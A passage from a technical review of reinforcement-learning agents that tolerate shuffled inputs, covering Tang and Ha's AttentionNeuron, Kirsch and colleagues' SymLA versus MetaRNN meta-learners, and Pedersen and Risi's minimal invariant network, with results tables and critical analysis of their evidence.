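| Every 50 steps | 163 | 2,319 | −20 | 772 |
| Every 100 steps | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| Every 200 steps | 318 | 2,493 | −2 | 774 |
| Every 500 steps | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| Never | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |

At the shortest interval between reshuffles, the Ant kept 80% of its score and the cart-pole agent only 23%, probably because a brief error does less harm in the Ant's task. A walking robot that receives a few bad commands may lose some speed, whereas a pole that tips over has to be swung up again, perhaps after another reshuffle. Ha and Tang describe the Ant as unaffected by a reshuffle every 200 steps, which is nearly right, since it lost 3% of its score.

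The Pong result is harder to explain. The image agents have no LSTM in this layer. They receive the last four frames, cut into patches, and the key for each patch combines the differences between successive frames with the previous action. If a reshuffle moved all four frames of a patch together, the latent code would stay the same and the score could not fall. The score did fall, so for a few steps after each reshuffle the layer must be comparing frames from different parts of the screen. Those steps are a small share of the game when reshuffles are 100 steps apart, yet the agent lost by ten points on average.

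CarRacing uses the same kind of keys, but its performance fell only slightly. Its policy has a memory further downstream and a running average of the latent code, both of which the Pong policy lacks, and these may help it handle the disturbed frames.

### Redundant, noisy and missing inputs

Because the layer adds up its inputs, it can accept any number of them. Tang and Ha gave the cart-pole agent each of its five readings twice, and it scored 471. When they replaced the five duplicates with random noise (standard deviation 0.1), it scored 461. An ordinary network trained on all ten readings scored 593 with the duplicates but only 137 with the noise.

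In both tests, the researchers halved the layer's output by hand, because the agent had not trained with a step that adjusts for the number of inputs. With duplicated readings, every sum is exactly twice the original, so halving it restores the original latent code, which explains the unchanged score.

The noise test is more informative, because invariance alone does not make a network ignore irrelevant inputs. Here the halving also applied to the contribution of the real readings, and the agent still performed adequately. But the noise was weak compared with a cosine or sine that ranges from −1 to 1, and the comparison with the ordinary network is unfair. That network had probably divided its reliance on each reading between the two copies, in different proportions for different readings, so removing one copy distorted the balance among the readings, whereas the invariant layer weakened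 all the real readings equally.

Tang and Ha also published an interactive demonstration in which the agent keeps working with ten noise channels alongside its five real ones. Resistance to noise seems to depend on training, though. In *Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics*, Adeel and Bilal (2026) found that after 100 training episodes with two noise channels, the original layer gave the noise channels substantial attention.

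To test how agents handle missing inputs, Tang and Ha removed patches of the Pong screen. An agent trained with 80% of the patches missing rarely beat the game's built-in opponent, but it did fairly well when given the full screen at test time, without further training. Tang and Ha reported that agents trained with 70% missing could match the opponent and also improved when given more patches.

### Converting policies that already exist

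Tang and Ha avoided some of the computation that evolution requires by copying controllers that already worked. In behavioural cloning, a student network learns from recordings to reproduce a teacher's actions. The teacher can be an ordinary network that depends on the order of its inputs, while the student has an AttentionNeuron layer that makes it invariant to that order.

For the Ant, Tang and Ha recorded 1,000 runs of 500 steps by the ordinary network that had scored 2,700. A student trained on these runs, with the same design as the evolved invariant agent, averaged 2,034 on shuffled readings, with a standard deviation of 948. The evolved agent had averaged 2,576, with a standard deviation of 75. Adding a layer and widening the hidden layers to 128 units raised the student's average to 2,579, but its standard deviation was still 457. Tang and Ha suggest that a small invariant network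 may not be able to express the teacher's solution.

The Pong agent was also a clone, trained to match the scores that its teacher assigned to the six possible actions. The teacher had learned by PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The student's layer received 196 patches of 6 by 6 pixels in arbitrary order and produced 400 codes, which the researchers arranged in a 20-by-20 grid and passed to a convolutional network. The layer thus had to create a usable spatial structure from unordered patches. The student won 21 to 0 on shuffled screens.

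This invariance covers the order of the patches but not the order of the pixels inside them. Each patch is a list of 144 numbers (36 pixels in four frames), and each position in that list has its own weights. Patches of 4 by 4 pixels worked to some extent, but single pixels failed, probably because one grey value, even over four frames, contains very little information about where on the screen it came from. Smaller patches also require more computation. CarRacing's 256 patches and 1,024 queries require about 262,000 attention weights per step, and single pixels would require 9.4 million.

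### Driving past unfamiliar backgrounds

Tang and Ha's broadest claim is that learning from a shuffled scene improves generalisation to changes other than reordering. Their evidence comes from CarRacing, where they replaced the green grass around the track with four different images at test time.

Tang and Ha built on AttentionAgent, the driving agent from *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020). It ranks patches of the screen by how much attention they receive from the other patches, keeps the top ten, and steers according to their locations. Tang and Ha put their layer in front of it, so that it ranked latent codes instead of patches. They also tested NetRand, which passes images through a random layer during training so that the agent cannot rely on particular colours and textures. The scores are averages over 100 runs, and the four background names are Tang and Ha's labels.

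| Agent | Training background | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 901 | −81 | −57 | −107 | −56 |
| NetRand | 480 | 20 | 356 | 533 | −27 |
| NetRand with AttentionAgent | 885 | −51 | 709 | 656 | 122 |
| AttentionNeuron with AttentionAgent | 801 | 646 | 503 | 661 | 171 |

AttentionAgent failed on all four new backgrounds without the layer, but drove reasonably well on three of them with it. Tang and Ha call most of the losses mild, but the agent with the layer still lost 17% to 37% of its score on those three backgrounds and 79% on DS. Freeman and colleagues associate scores above about 800 with driving that has only occasional errors, and none of the results on the new backgrounds reached that level.

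It is much less clear that invariance was responsible. A new background changes the contents of the patches, while invariance only concerns the order in which the same contents arrive. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* shows that such properties can be separate. Its agents need one component to tolerate shuffled objects and another to tolerate a scene that has moved, and an agent missing either one fails the corresponding test.

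The shuffling itself also cannot have taught the agent anything. An invariant layer produces the same latent code for every fixed order, so the rest of the policy would learn from identical inputs whether or not the patches were shuffled. Ha and Tang write that the extra difficulty of unordered observations in training improves generalisation, but any benefit must come from the structure of the layer.

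That structure introduced several changes at once. The layer computes keys from differences between frames instead of from the images themselves, adds the previous action, normalises each patch and compresses the scene before the vote. Any of these could reduce the influence of an unfamiliar background. Tang and Ha similarly suspect that the layer learned to discard information irrelevant to driving. Their attention maps partly support this, since the 1,024 queries concentrated on only 10 to 20 different patches at a time, mostly along the edges of the road, including on a new background.

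A decisive test would compare this agent with one that has the same layer plus a label for each patch's position, which would remove only the invariance. The paper doesn't include that test. Its results do show that an agent can cope with some new backgrounds without invariance. NetRand with AttentionAgent, which would fail on shuffled patches, beat the invariant agent by 206 points on Mt. Fuji and scored about the same on Ukiyoe, though it failed on KOF. The CarRacing results therefore support using this particular layer to defend against some visual changes, but they are weak evidence that invariance to order helps with anything other than shuffled inputs.

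The design also made the first version of the agent jitter left and right, even on straight road. Tang and Ha suspected that constant steering kept the picture changing and so made the frame differences more informative. They stopped the jitter by averaging the latent code over time.

### Faster variants in 2025 and 2026

Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, kept the overall design and changed the keys. Before the comparison with the queries, they replace K by

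K′ = K² + 2K + Q|1 + K|,

which lets the attention weights depend on the keys in a more complicated way. The number of trained weights rises from 913 to 998 for cart-pole and from 2,504 to 3,428 for the Ant. On a single workstation, training converged much sooner.

| Environment | Original layer, iterations | Days | Modified layer, iterations | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 14,000 | 6 | 5,000 | 2 |
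| Ant | 15,000 | 36 | 5,000 | 9 |
| CarRacing | 4,000 | 73 | 700 | 25 |
| Pong (cloning) | 90,000 | 16 | 9,000 | 2 |

The final scores were close to Tang and Ha's or slightly better: 512 on cart-pole, 2,582 on the Ant, 827 on CarRacing and 21 on Pong.

Muzaffar and colleagues state that the new layer remains permutation-invariant, but they do not compare its scores on ordered and shuffled inputs. The formula does not fully confirm the claim, because the paper does not specify how Q's 16 rows combine with K's five in cart-pole. The order of the inputs still doesn't matter if every query combines with every key, but if the rows combine one by one, each input is again tied to a position.

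Adeel and Bilal, who made a related change to Tang and Ha's code, tested agents with both ordered and shuffled readings. On cart-pole, after 10,000 training episodes, their agent scored 538 with ordered readings and 536 with shuffled ones, while Tang and Ha's original layer scored 340 in both cases. On the Ant, after 1,000 episodes, shuffling reduced their agent's score from 1,170 to 280 and the original layer's from 121 to 30. Short training cannot explain these losses, because an exactly invariant layer gives the same result for any fixed order even before training. Either the order changed during the test episodes, or the programs did not implement the invariance exactly.

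Neither variant can handle reordered actions. The last layer still has separate weights for each action. Swapping two of the Ant's motors would also interfere with how the modules identify their sensors, because every module receives the previous action as a list in fixed order and learns what to expect from each entry. Tang and Ha proposed giving each motor its own module but left this to future work, and methods for reordered actions appeared mainly from 2023 onwards.

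## Permuted controls and swapped rewards in agents that learn to learn, 2021 to 2022

Tang and Ha's agent handled shuffled sensors but not renumbered actions. It also received no reward signal while acting, so it could not have detected a change of goal. An agent that kept learning after training might adapt to all of these changes by relearning what each reading, action and object means. Meta-reinforcement learning aims to produce such agents by training them across many lifetimes so that they learn how to learn within a single one.

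In a paper released in 2021 and published in June 2022, Kirsch and colleagues tested whether agents that learn to learn can relearn a changed layout of observations and actions. The usual design did not, which they attributed to "over-specialization". They also built an alternative, symmetric learning agents (SymLA), in which no trained weight belongs to a particular observation or action.

### Learning with frozen weights

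The usual design for agents that learn to learn comes from *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). The agent is a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from each step to the next as its memory. It receives the observation, its previous action and the reward that followed. Kirsch and colleagues call this agent the MetaRNN.

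A memory-based agent that learns to learn is trained in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent starts a lifetime with a blank memory in an environment drawn from a training set. It plays one or more episodes there, keeping its memory between them while its weights stay fixed. In the outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward per lifetime. After training, the weights stay frozen, so the agent can store what it learns only in its memory. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the outer loop as slow learning and the inner loop as fast adaptation.

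The method works well on multi-armed bandits, a standard test of learning from reward. A bandit has several levers, called arms, each with its own unknown probability of giving a reward. Duan and colleagues tested their agent on five-armed bandits with random reward probabilities. In 100 pulls it collected 78.7 rewards on average, compared with 78.3 for the Gittins index, a method derived from the theory of optimal play, and 49.9 for random pulling. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their agent's input, its performance fell to chance, which showed that it had been learning from reward.

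A MetaRNN has the feedback it needs to discover a new layout. If action 0 starts to push CartPole's cart right instead of left, the network receives the command, the resulting movement and the reward, so it might be able to work out the new numbering within a few steps.

But Duan and colleagues say the agent must adapt, provided that different environments require different strategies. If all the training environments share a layout, the agent can treat that layout as fixed and never has to learn it.

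### When not learning is optimal

Kirsch and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed bandit whose first arm gives much more reward than its second throughout training. Suppose the arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a lifetime lasts 100 pulls. An agent that always pulls the first arm receives 90 rewards on average, the highest average possible. If the arms change places, the same agent receives 10 on average.

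The table compares it with random pulling and with an ideal learner that knows the two probabilities but considers both arrangements equally likely.

| Player | Expected rewards, training arrangement | Expected rewards, arms exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Always pulls the first arm | 90 | 10 |
| Pulls at random | 50 | 50 |
| Ideal learner | 89.4 | 89.4 |

The ideal learner loses about 0.6 of a reward while it finds the better arm. That is small compared with the loss of 80 that learning can avoid, but training on a single arrangement never includes a case with that larger loss. Because 90 is higher than 89.4, the outer loop favours the agent that ignores its rewards. This behaviour is optimal for the agent's training environments, so it is not a training failure.

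In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) provide evidence that recurrent agents approach this optimum. They trained agents on 14 simple prediction and bandit tasks for which the best strategy is known. The agents behaved almost exactly like a Bayes-optimal player, which starts with the correct probability for each possible task and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) had already argued for this on theoretical grounds.

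Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. Under the training payouts, the chance of ten failures in a row on the first arm would be one in ten billion. Yet a player that is Bayes-optimal for that training would still pull the first arm again, because it gives zero probability to the arms having been swapped.

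Exchanging the arms in one training lifetime out of 100 would change the optimal behaviour. The odds of an exchange would start at 1 to 99. Each failure on the first arm is nine times as likely after an exchange, so three failures raise the odds to 729 to 99, and the best response is to switch arms. A real network might need exchanges in more than 1% of lifetimes to learn this, because rare cases have little influence on its weights.

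The MetaRNN does learn when training requires it. One of the bandits that Kirsch and colleagues took from Wang and colleagues has the same two payouts but assigns them to the arms at random in each lifetime. In his doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) reports that a MetaRNN trained on this bandit lost only 0.64 of a reward over 100 pulls, close to the ideal learner's loss. The network can therefore learn from reward, but what it learns about depends on what varied in training.

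Wang and colleagues present this dependence as a strength, because a learning procedure fitted to its training tasks can be faster than a general one. But it is also a risk when something that never varied in training later changes, as the exchanged arms show.

### Why ordinary training treats all positions alike

An agent that starts from random weights and learns by backpropagation would find the better arm in either arrangement. Kirsch and colleagues trace this to a symmetry in the learning rule. For one layer with inputs x_a, outputs y_b and weights w_ab, leaving out the nonlinear functions, the rule consists of three steps:

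- forward pass: y_b = Σ_a x_a w_ab
- backward pass: ε_a = Σ_b δ_b w_ab
- update: Δw_ab = −α x_a δ_b

Here δ_b is the error signal at output b, ε_a is the error passed back to input a, and α is the step size. The subscripts only identify which input and output a weight connects. Every weight uses the same formula and the same step size.

For example, a unit might receive a cart position of −1 and a pole angle of 0.05, with starting weights of 0.3 for the position and −0.2 for the angle. In a second training run, the two readings swap places, and so do their starting weights. The error signal is 2 and the step size is 0.1.

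| | Original order | Readings and weights exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | −1, 0.05 | 0.05, −1 |
| Starting weights | 0.3, −0.2 | −0.2, 0.3 |
| Output | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Weight changes | 0.2, −0.01 | −0.01, 0.2 |
| New weights | 0.5, −0.21 | −0.21, 0.5 |

Both runs produce the same output, so they take the same action and receive the same error signal, and each weight changes by the same amount as its counterpart. The new weights are again the same pair in the opposite order, so the two runs behave identically throughout training.

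If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, the pair (−0.2, 0.3) is as likely as (0.3, −0.2). Training on the new layout can therefore produce the same policies as before, with the same probabilities, even though in practice nobody swaps the starting weights to suit it.

The argument also applies to the output positions, and so to the numbering of actions, if the objective treats all actions alike. More precisely, Kirsch and colleagues require that renumbering the outputs renumbers their gradients in the same way, a condition that common policy-gradient methods satisfy.

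Li, Zhang and Arora proved the result for input order in fully connected networks in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020). They showed that it also holds for the training methods Adam and AdaGrad, which adapt the step size for each weight, and that only the first layer's starting weights need to be independent and identically distributed. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) states the same property for plain gradient descent.

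Li and colleagues studied a disadvantage of this symmetry: a learner that treats every order of the pixels alike cannot use the fact that some pixels are neighbours. They constructed an image-like classification task in which any such learner needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas a convolutional network can learn from a constant number.

Only the training process has the symmetry, so if a finished policy's inputs are swapped, it must keep training to recover.

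### Where the MetaRNN loses the symmetry

In its simplest form, the MetaRNN updates its memory by

h_b ← σ(Σ_a z_a v_ab),

where h_b is one element of the memory and z lists everything the network receives: the old memory, the observation, the last reward and the last action. The function σ is nonlinear.

This formula resembles the forward pass above, but in the MetaRNN the memory h adapts, and the trained weights v are the rule that changes it. When an agent learns by backpropagation, the weights w adapt, and the same rule changes all of them. Each element of the MetaRNN's memory has its own column of v, so training can give each one a different rule. One element may come to track the third reading as a pole angle, and another may record what happened after action 1.

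If the readings then swap places, the element built for an angle receives a position and processes it as an angle. Rearranging v would fix this, but v is frozen. Because v was trained on one layout, symmetry among the random starting values can't help at this point.

The MetaRNN also has far more weights than memory. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) points out that a recurrent network with N memory elements has on the order of N² weights. The network that Wang and colleagues used for bandits had 48 recurrent units, with 9,216 weights in the connections among them alone. Such a network has ample room to store facts about its training tasks but little for learning new ones. Kirsch and Schmidhuber recommend the opposite ratio, with a small learning rule and a large memory.

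According to *RL³* (2023), agents that adapt by policy gradients typically generalise better to unfamiliar tasks than agents in which one network does everything. Kirsch and colleagues proposed that single-network agents generalise worse partly because they lack symmetries, and built SymLA to test this.

### SymLA's shared learning rule

SymLA replaces every weight of an ordinary network layer with a small recurrent network, an LSTM. All the LSTMs share one set of trained weights, but each has its own memory. CartPole has four readings and two actions, so SymLA uses eight LSTMs, one for each pair of reading and action. For example, one LSTM connects the pole angle to the left push.

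At each step, the LSTM that connects reading a to action b updates its memory h_ab by

h_ab ← f_θ(h_ab, o_a, u_b, r, F_b, B_a).

Here f_θ is the shared LSTM and θ its weights. The reading is o_a, and u_b is 1 if the agent's last action was b and 0 otherwise. The last reward, r, goes to every LSTM. The other two inputs are messages of eight numbers each, through which the LSTMs exchange information:

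F_b = Σ_a f_F(h_ab) and B_a = Σ_b f_B(h_ab).

The forward message F_b combines the memories of all the LSTMs connected to action b, and the backward message B_a combines the memories of those connected to reading a. The functions f_F and f_B are also the same everywhere. After two rounds of updates, the first number in F_b becomes the score for action b, and the agent draws its action with probabilities based on these scores.

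Each LSTM thus receives the inputs a learning rule for its connection would need: the reading, whether the agent took the action, and the reward. Its memory acts as an ordinary weight, and θ determines how that memory changes. Judging by the published code, θ and the message functions together have about 2,600 trained parameters in the control and grid-world experiments, regardless of the number of readings and actions.

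Reordering the readings or renumbering the actions only changes which LSTM occupies which place in the grid. The LSTMs share all their weights, and their starting memories are independent draws from one distribution. So, as with backpropagation, SymLA's lifetimes have the same statistics under the new layout as under the old one. In the published code, all memories start at zero, so the LSTMs are identical at first.

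As with Tang and Ha's layer, the guarantee holds only while the layout stays fixed, which here means for the agent's whole lifetime. Kirsch and colleagues did not test reshuffling the layout partway through a lifetime.

They used evolution strategies for the outer loop, as Tang and Ha had done, because backpropagating through a lifetime of 500 steps would have required storing the network's activity at every step.

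The architecture had already worked for classification. Kirsch and Schmidhuber trained a version with about 2,400 shared weights and 257,200 memory elements to learn to recognise handwritten digits. With its weights frozen, it could then learn to classify pictures of clothing. A standard recurrent network overfitted heavily in the same comparison, according to Kirsch's thesis.

### Bandits with unfamiliar numbers of arms

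Kirsch and colleagues first tested the two agents on five types of two-armed bandit in which each arm was equally likely to be the better one. They expected symmetry not to help, because training already included both arrangements, and the agents did perform similarly. They measured regret, the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. When the two payout probabilities were independent in both training and testing, the MetaRNN's regret over 100 pulls was 1.9 and SymLA's was 2.5. On the hardest type, with payout probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the MetaRNN's regret was 3.0 and SymLA's was 2.5.

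They then changed the number of arms between training and testing. A MetaRNN has no output for an additional arm, but SymLA only needs more copies of its LSTM. The table gives SymLA's regret.

| Arms in training | Tested on 2 | Tested on 8 | Tested on 10 | Tested on 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 10 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 12 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 17 |

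Agents trained on 8, 10 or 12 arms did about equally well when tested on any of those numbers. The agent trained on two arms did not generalise to more, which Kirsch and colleagues attribute to a specialised solution that exists only for two. An agent that can accept another action may therefore still handle it poorly.

Kirsch and colleagues give the lifetime as 100 pulls, but a pull can lose at most 1, so the reported regret of 120 is impossible. Either the lifetimes were longer or the unit was different. With two arms, random pulling has a regret of about 17 over 100 pulls, so the agent trained on 12 arms, which had a regret of 20, did worse than chance if the lifetimes were 100 pulls long but much better than chance if they were 300.

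### Shuffled readings and actions in control tasks

The main test of layout used three classic control tasks, CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing up a two-part arm by driving only the middle joint. In MountainCar, it has to rock a weak car back and forth until the car can climb a hill. Kirsch and colleagues trained agents separately on each task with the readings and actions in their usual order, then tested the agents for lifetimes of 500 steps in both that order and shuffled ones. CartPole alone has 48 layouts, because its readings can be ordered in 24 ways and its actions can be numbered in two.

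With the usual layout, the MetaRNN and SymLA performed comparably on all three tasks. Shuffling made the MetaRNN fail, even though it still received its rewards and previous actions. SymLA's performance did not drop.

The unchanged score follows from SymLA's design, as it did with Tang and Ha's order-independent layer. SymLA's result on the usual layout is more informative. Its symmetry stops it from storing that layout in its weights, so it has to identify the readings and actions afresh in every lifetime, even when the order is the usual one. Its curves stayed close to those of a MetaRNN whose weights already encoded the layout, so this identification reduced reward only slightly in these small tasks.

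The experiment does not show that SymLA can learn a new control task. For the CartPole test, its weights came from training on CartPole, so they could encode general facts about how carts and poles move, such as how an angle and its velocity change together. SymLA may have recognised CartPole despite the shuffled interface, with little help from the reward.

### Swapping the heart and the trap

In the grid world with one heart and one trap, only the reward distinguished the two objects. Kirsch and colleagues placed the agent and both objects at random in every episode. The observation was a three-channel image showing the positions of the agent, the heart and the trap.

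The trained MetaRNN headed for the heart from the first episode of each lifetime. When Kirsch and colleagues swapped the two rewards, it kept collecting hearts and receiving negative rewards until the lifetime ended. It received the reward as an input, but the heart had always given a positive reward in training, so the reward had never provided new information about the objects.

SymLA started each lifetime with rewards near zero and gradually collected more of the positive object, before and after the rewards were swapped. Kirsch and colleagues explain this by arguing that swapping the rewards is equivalent to swapping two input channels.

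| Situation | First channel | Second channel | Third channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Agent | Heart, +1 | Trap, −1 |
| Rewards exchanged | Agent | Heart, −1 | Trap, +1 |
| Rewards and channels exchanged | Agent | Trap, +1 | Heart, −1 |

Everything the agent receives in the last situation is the same as in training. The second channel shows an object worth +1 and the third an object worth −1. The agent never receives the words "heart" and "trap", and the objects appear in random places, so their positions don't identify them. Swapping the rewards therefore differs from training only by a swap of channels, to which SymLA is invariant.

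SymLA's success after the exchange is therefore not separate evidence of learning, since it had to match the result before the exchange, apart from chance. The improvement within each lifetime is stronger evidence of learning from reward than the control tasks provide, because SymLA starts out unable to tell the two objects apart and can come to prefer the right one only by such learning.

SymLA learned slowly and had not reached the MetaRNN's original level of reward after 500 steps. Kirsch and colleagues expected it to catch up in a longer lifetime if it had acquired a truly general learning algorithm, but they did not test a longer lifetime.

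Part of the delay is inevitable, because the agent will sometimes collect the bad object before it has learned which one is good. SymLA's input format probably adds to the delay. The published code flattens the image into a list, so each square in each channel becomes a separate input. A 5-by-5 board with three channels would have 75 inputs, and SymLA would begin every lifetime with no information about which inputs show the agent or which squares are adjacent. Neither fact changes between lifetimes, so a network with less symmetry could have stored both in its weights. Li and colleagues identified this disadvantage in learners that treat all pixel orders alike.

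### From a grid world to CartPole

In one experiment, Kirsch and colleagues trained agents on a grid world and tested them on CartPole. To make learning easier, they rewarded each step in the grid world according to how much closer it brought the agent to a target square. The targets and starting positions were random. In CartPole, the agent earned rewards for keeping the pole upright and the cart near the centre.

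The grid world's observations are zeros and ones, while CartPole's vary continuously. Kirsch and colleagues therefore drew a new random matrix for each lifetime and multiplied the observations by it, producing 16 numbers that each mixed the original values. Later researchers developed such random projections into a standalone training method.

Although SymLA had trained only on the grid world, it improved during its lifetimes on CartPole and did better than a random policy. The MetaRNN showed no such transfer. SymLA could not have relied on stored knowledge of carts and poles here, so this result is better evidence for a general learning rule than the results on the shuffled control tasks.

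The improvement was small. In the published curves, SymLA's advantage over the random policy stays below 0.15 reward per step on CartPole, where a common version of this reward has a maximum of 1. Kirsch concedes in his thesis that the generalisation is "still quite limited" and suggests using more training environments and higher-capacity networks. SymLA was also weak in later experiments where one agent had to learn several tasks.

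The experiment also does not show how much of the transfer comes from SymLA's symmetry and how much from the random projection. The projection gives every input position a new meaning in each lifetime, which discourages any network from relying on positions. Kirsch and colleagues considered the projection necessary for the transfer but did not report how SymLA performed without it.

### Computing costs and the number of training runs

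SymLA runs an LSTM in place of each ordinary weight, which would need only one multiplication per step. Kirsch and colleagues estimate that if SymLA has as many LSTMs as a MetaRNN has weights, it is slower by a factor of N², where N is the size of each LSTM's memory. With N = 16, both training and use would be 256 times slower. They note that fewer LSTMs may be enough, since each can do more than a single weight.

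The outer loop also requires a lot of computation. In every experiment except the bandits, it ran for 20,000 rounds, each testing 512 variations of the weights for ten lifetimes of 500 steps. One training run therefore took about 51 billion environment steps, even on tasks as small as CartPole.

This may be why the main results come from only three training runs per agent. Kirsch and colleagues tested the trained agents in 100 lifetimes, which gives a good estimate of how those agents perform but little information about what another training run would produce. If one training run in three went badly, there would be about a 30% chance that none of the three runs did. The MetaRNN's failure on shuffled inputs is less doubtful, because we would expect it from both its training objective and its structure. The small differences between the two agents on bandits and the modest transfer to CartPole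 are much less certain.

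## What a network needs in order to tolerate reordering, 2022 to 2024

AttentionNeuron uses attention and SymLA uses a grid of small learning networks, but both tolerate reordered inputs. Pedersen and Risi asked what such designs have in common and built the simplest network they could with that property.

They arrived at two conditions. No trained weight anywhere in the network may be tied to a particular input position, and the network must pool its inputs into a summary whose size doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Averaging meets the second condition, since the average of any quantity of numbers is a single number. As in AttentionNeuron, the layers after the pooling can be ordinary.

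A function that meets both conditions has the form

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = g(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)),

where φ is the same for every input. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) recounts a proof by Zaheer and colleagues that every permutation-invariant function can take this form. So pooling need not lose anything except the order. Suppose φ turns a reading x into the pair (x, x²). The readings 0.3 and −1 then give the sums −0.7 and 1.09, and no other two numbers give the same sums.

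### The minimal model

In Pedersen and Risi's model, each reading goes to its own input unit, a small recurrent network with a memory of 16 numbers. The input units share all their weights but keep separate memories, which start each episode with slight random noise. Each unit outputs 24 numbers, which the model averages across units. Another recurrent network, the integrator, processes the average, and two ordinary layers turn its output into a score for each action. The integrator also sends its output back to the input units. This feedback accounts for most of the model's 24,064 weights on CartPole (the version without it has 5,584), but it made little difference to the results.

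The researchers trained the model separately on CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar with evolution strategies, always with the readings in their usual order. Training stopped when the average score reached a target, such as 495 on CartPole, or after 5,000 generations. The full model needed hundreds of generations of 128 variations each, a small fraction of the computation that SymLA needed.

The table compares the model with a memoryless variant and with a standard recurrent network that has separate weights for each input. Scores are averages over 1,000 episodes for the best of five training runs. In Acrobot and MountainCar, the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, so scores closer to zero are better.

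| Task | Network | New order each episode | Reshuffled every 100 steps | Every 10 steps | Every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Full model | 485.2 | 488.5 | 489.6 | 481.8 |
| CartPole | Memoryless variant | 496.4 | 494.7 | 497.6 | 496.1 |
| CartPole | Standard recurrent | 172.8 | 73.4 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Acrobot | Full model | −108.9 | −106.8 | −108.2 | −104.5 |
| Acrobot | Memoryless variant | −118.5 | −121.8 | −123.9 | −116.5 |
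| Acrobot | Standard recurrent | −396.3 | −293.4 | −279.3 | −280.1 |
| MountainCar | Full model | −99.5 | −99.7 | −100.0 | −107.5 |
| MountainCar | Memoryless variant | −104.8 | −105.2 | −105.2 | −105.0 |
| MountainCar | Standard recurrent | −149.4 | −146.3 | −180.1 | −193.3 |

The first column of scores overstates how well the standard network tolerates reordering, because a random order is sometimes the training order. MountainCar has only two readings, so this happens in half of the episodes. A network that needs about 100 steps in its own order and runs out of time at 200 in the other would average −150, with a standard deviation of 50. The reported values are −149.4 and 48.3, so the network probably failed almost every time the two readings were swapped. On CartPole, only one order in 24 is the training order, so to average 173 the network must also have kept the pole up fairly well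 in some of the other orders.

Doubling every input did not hurt the invariant networks either. On CartPole with eight inputs, the full model scored 488.3 and the memoryless variant scored 496.4. Doubling cannot hurt the memoryless variant because it relies on an average, which does not change when every item appears twice.

The full model's performance stayed steady under reshuffling, whereas AttentionNeuron lost most of its score on cart-pole swing-up when reshuffling was frequent. The two models differ in design, but they were also tested on different tasks, and the memoryless variant's results suggest that the task matters a great deal.

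### Balancing a pole without knowing which sensor is which

Pedersen and Risi made the memoryless variant by replacing every recurrent part with feedforward layers. The variant's action at each step depends only on the numbers it receives at that step, regardless of their order, so reshuffling can't affect it, however often it happens. The small differences along its rows in the table are due to chance.

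A memoryless network can't identify a sensor by following its signal over time, as Tang and Ha's modules do. It can use only the size of the readings, which helps little on CartPole. According to the Farama Foundation, all four readings start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, so nothing in the first observation distinguishes an angle from a velocity. Yet the best memoryless network averaged 496 out of 500.

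One likely reason is that the cart should be pushed in the direction of each of the four readings' signs. If the pole leans or rotates to the right, the cart should be pushed right. Less obviously, the same applies when the cart is too far right, because pushing it further right tips the pole to the left, and the cart can then follow the pole back to the centre. A network that treats every positive number as a reason to push right therefore starts from roughly the correct rule. It still has to get the proportions about right, and Pedersen and Risi do not analyse how the evolved network does this.

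In the other tasks, the values give more clues about which reading is which. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page gives a range of −1.2 to 0.6 for the car's position and −0.07 to 0.07 for its velocity, so any number outside the narrower range must be the position. Acrobot offers fewer clues than Mountain Car. Gymnasium's description lists six readings, of which four are sines and cosines between −1 and 1 and two are angular velocities that can be much larger.

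This suggests, though Pedersen and Risi do not draw the conclusion themselves, that a high score on shuffled CartPole is not evidence that an agent has worked out which sensor is which, because the task can be solved without doing so. The same is true for agents with memory, including the full model. Plots of the full model's memories during one CartPole episode show the four input units settling into distinct roles and quickly exchanging them after a reshuffle, so it may well identify its sensors, but its score would be much the same if it didn't. SymLA's CartPole result is open to the same doubt about the sensor readings, but not about the renumbered actions, which no agent can sort out from a single observation.

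These tasks are also easy enough that untrained networks sometimes do well on them. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tested several small networks, each with 10,000 sets of random weights and no training. On a 200-step version of CartPole, which the researchers call trivial, over 3% of the linear networks averaged more than 195. On Acrobot, the best ten linear networks scored about −80 or better, ahead of both evolved invariant networks, although Pedersen and Risi stopped training at −96 rather than seeking the best possible score. MountainCar is harder to solve by luck, and the best random network there scored −120.

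Memory still helped in training, because evolution usually failed to find a solution within 5,000 generations when the input units had none. The scores of 496 therefore come from a favourable run. Pedersen and Risi expect networks to need memory, and some signal shared across the network, more when the readings overlap more in value. A harder test of sensor identification would use a task in which the same collection of numbers often requires different actions. Cart-pole swing-up may be closer to such a task, because frequent reshuffling badly hurt AttentionNeuron there.

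### Outputs that share weights

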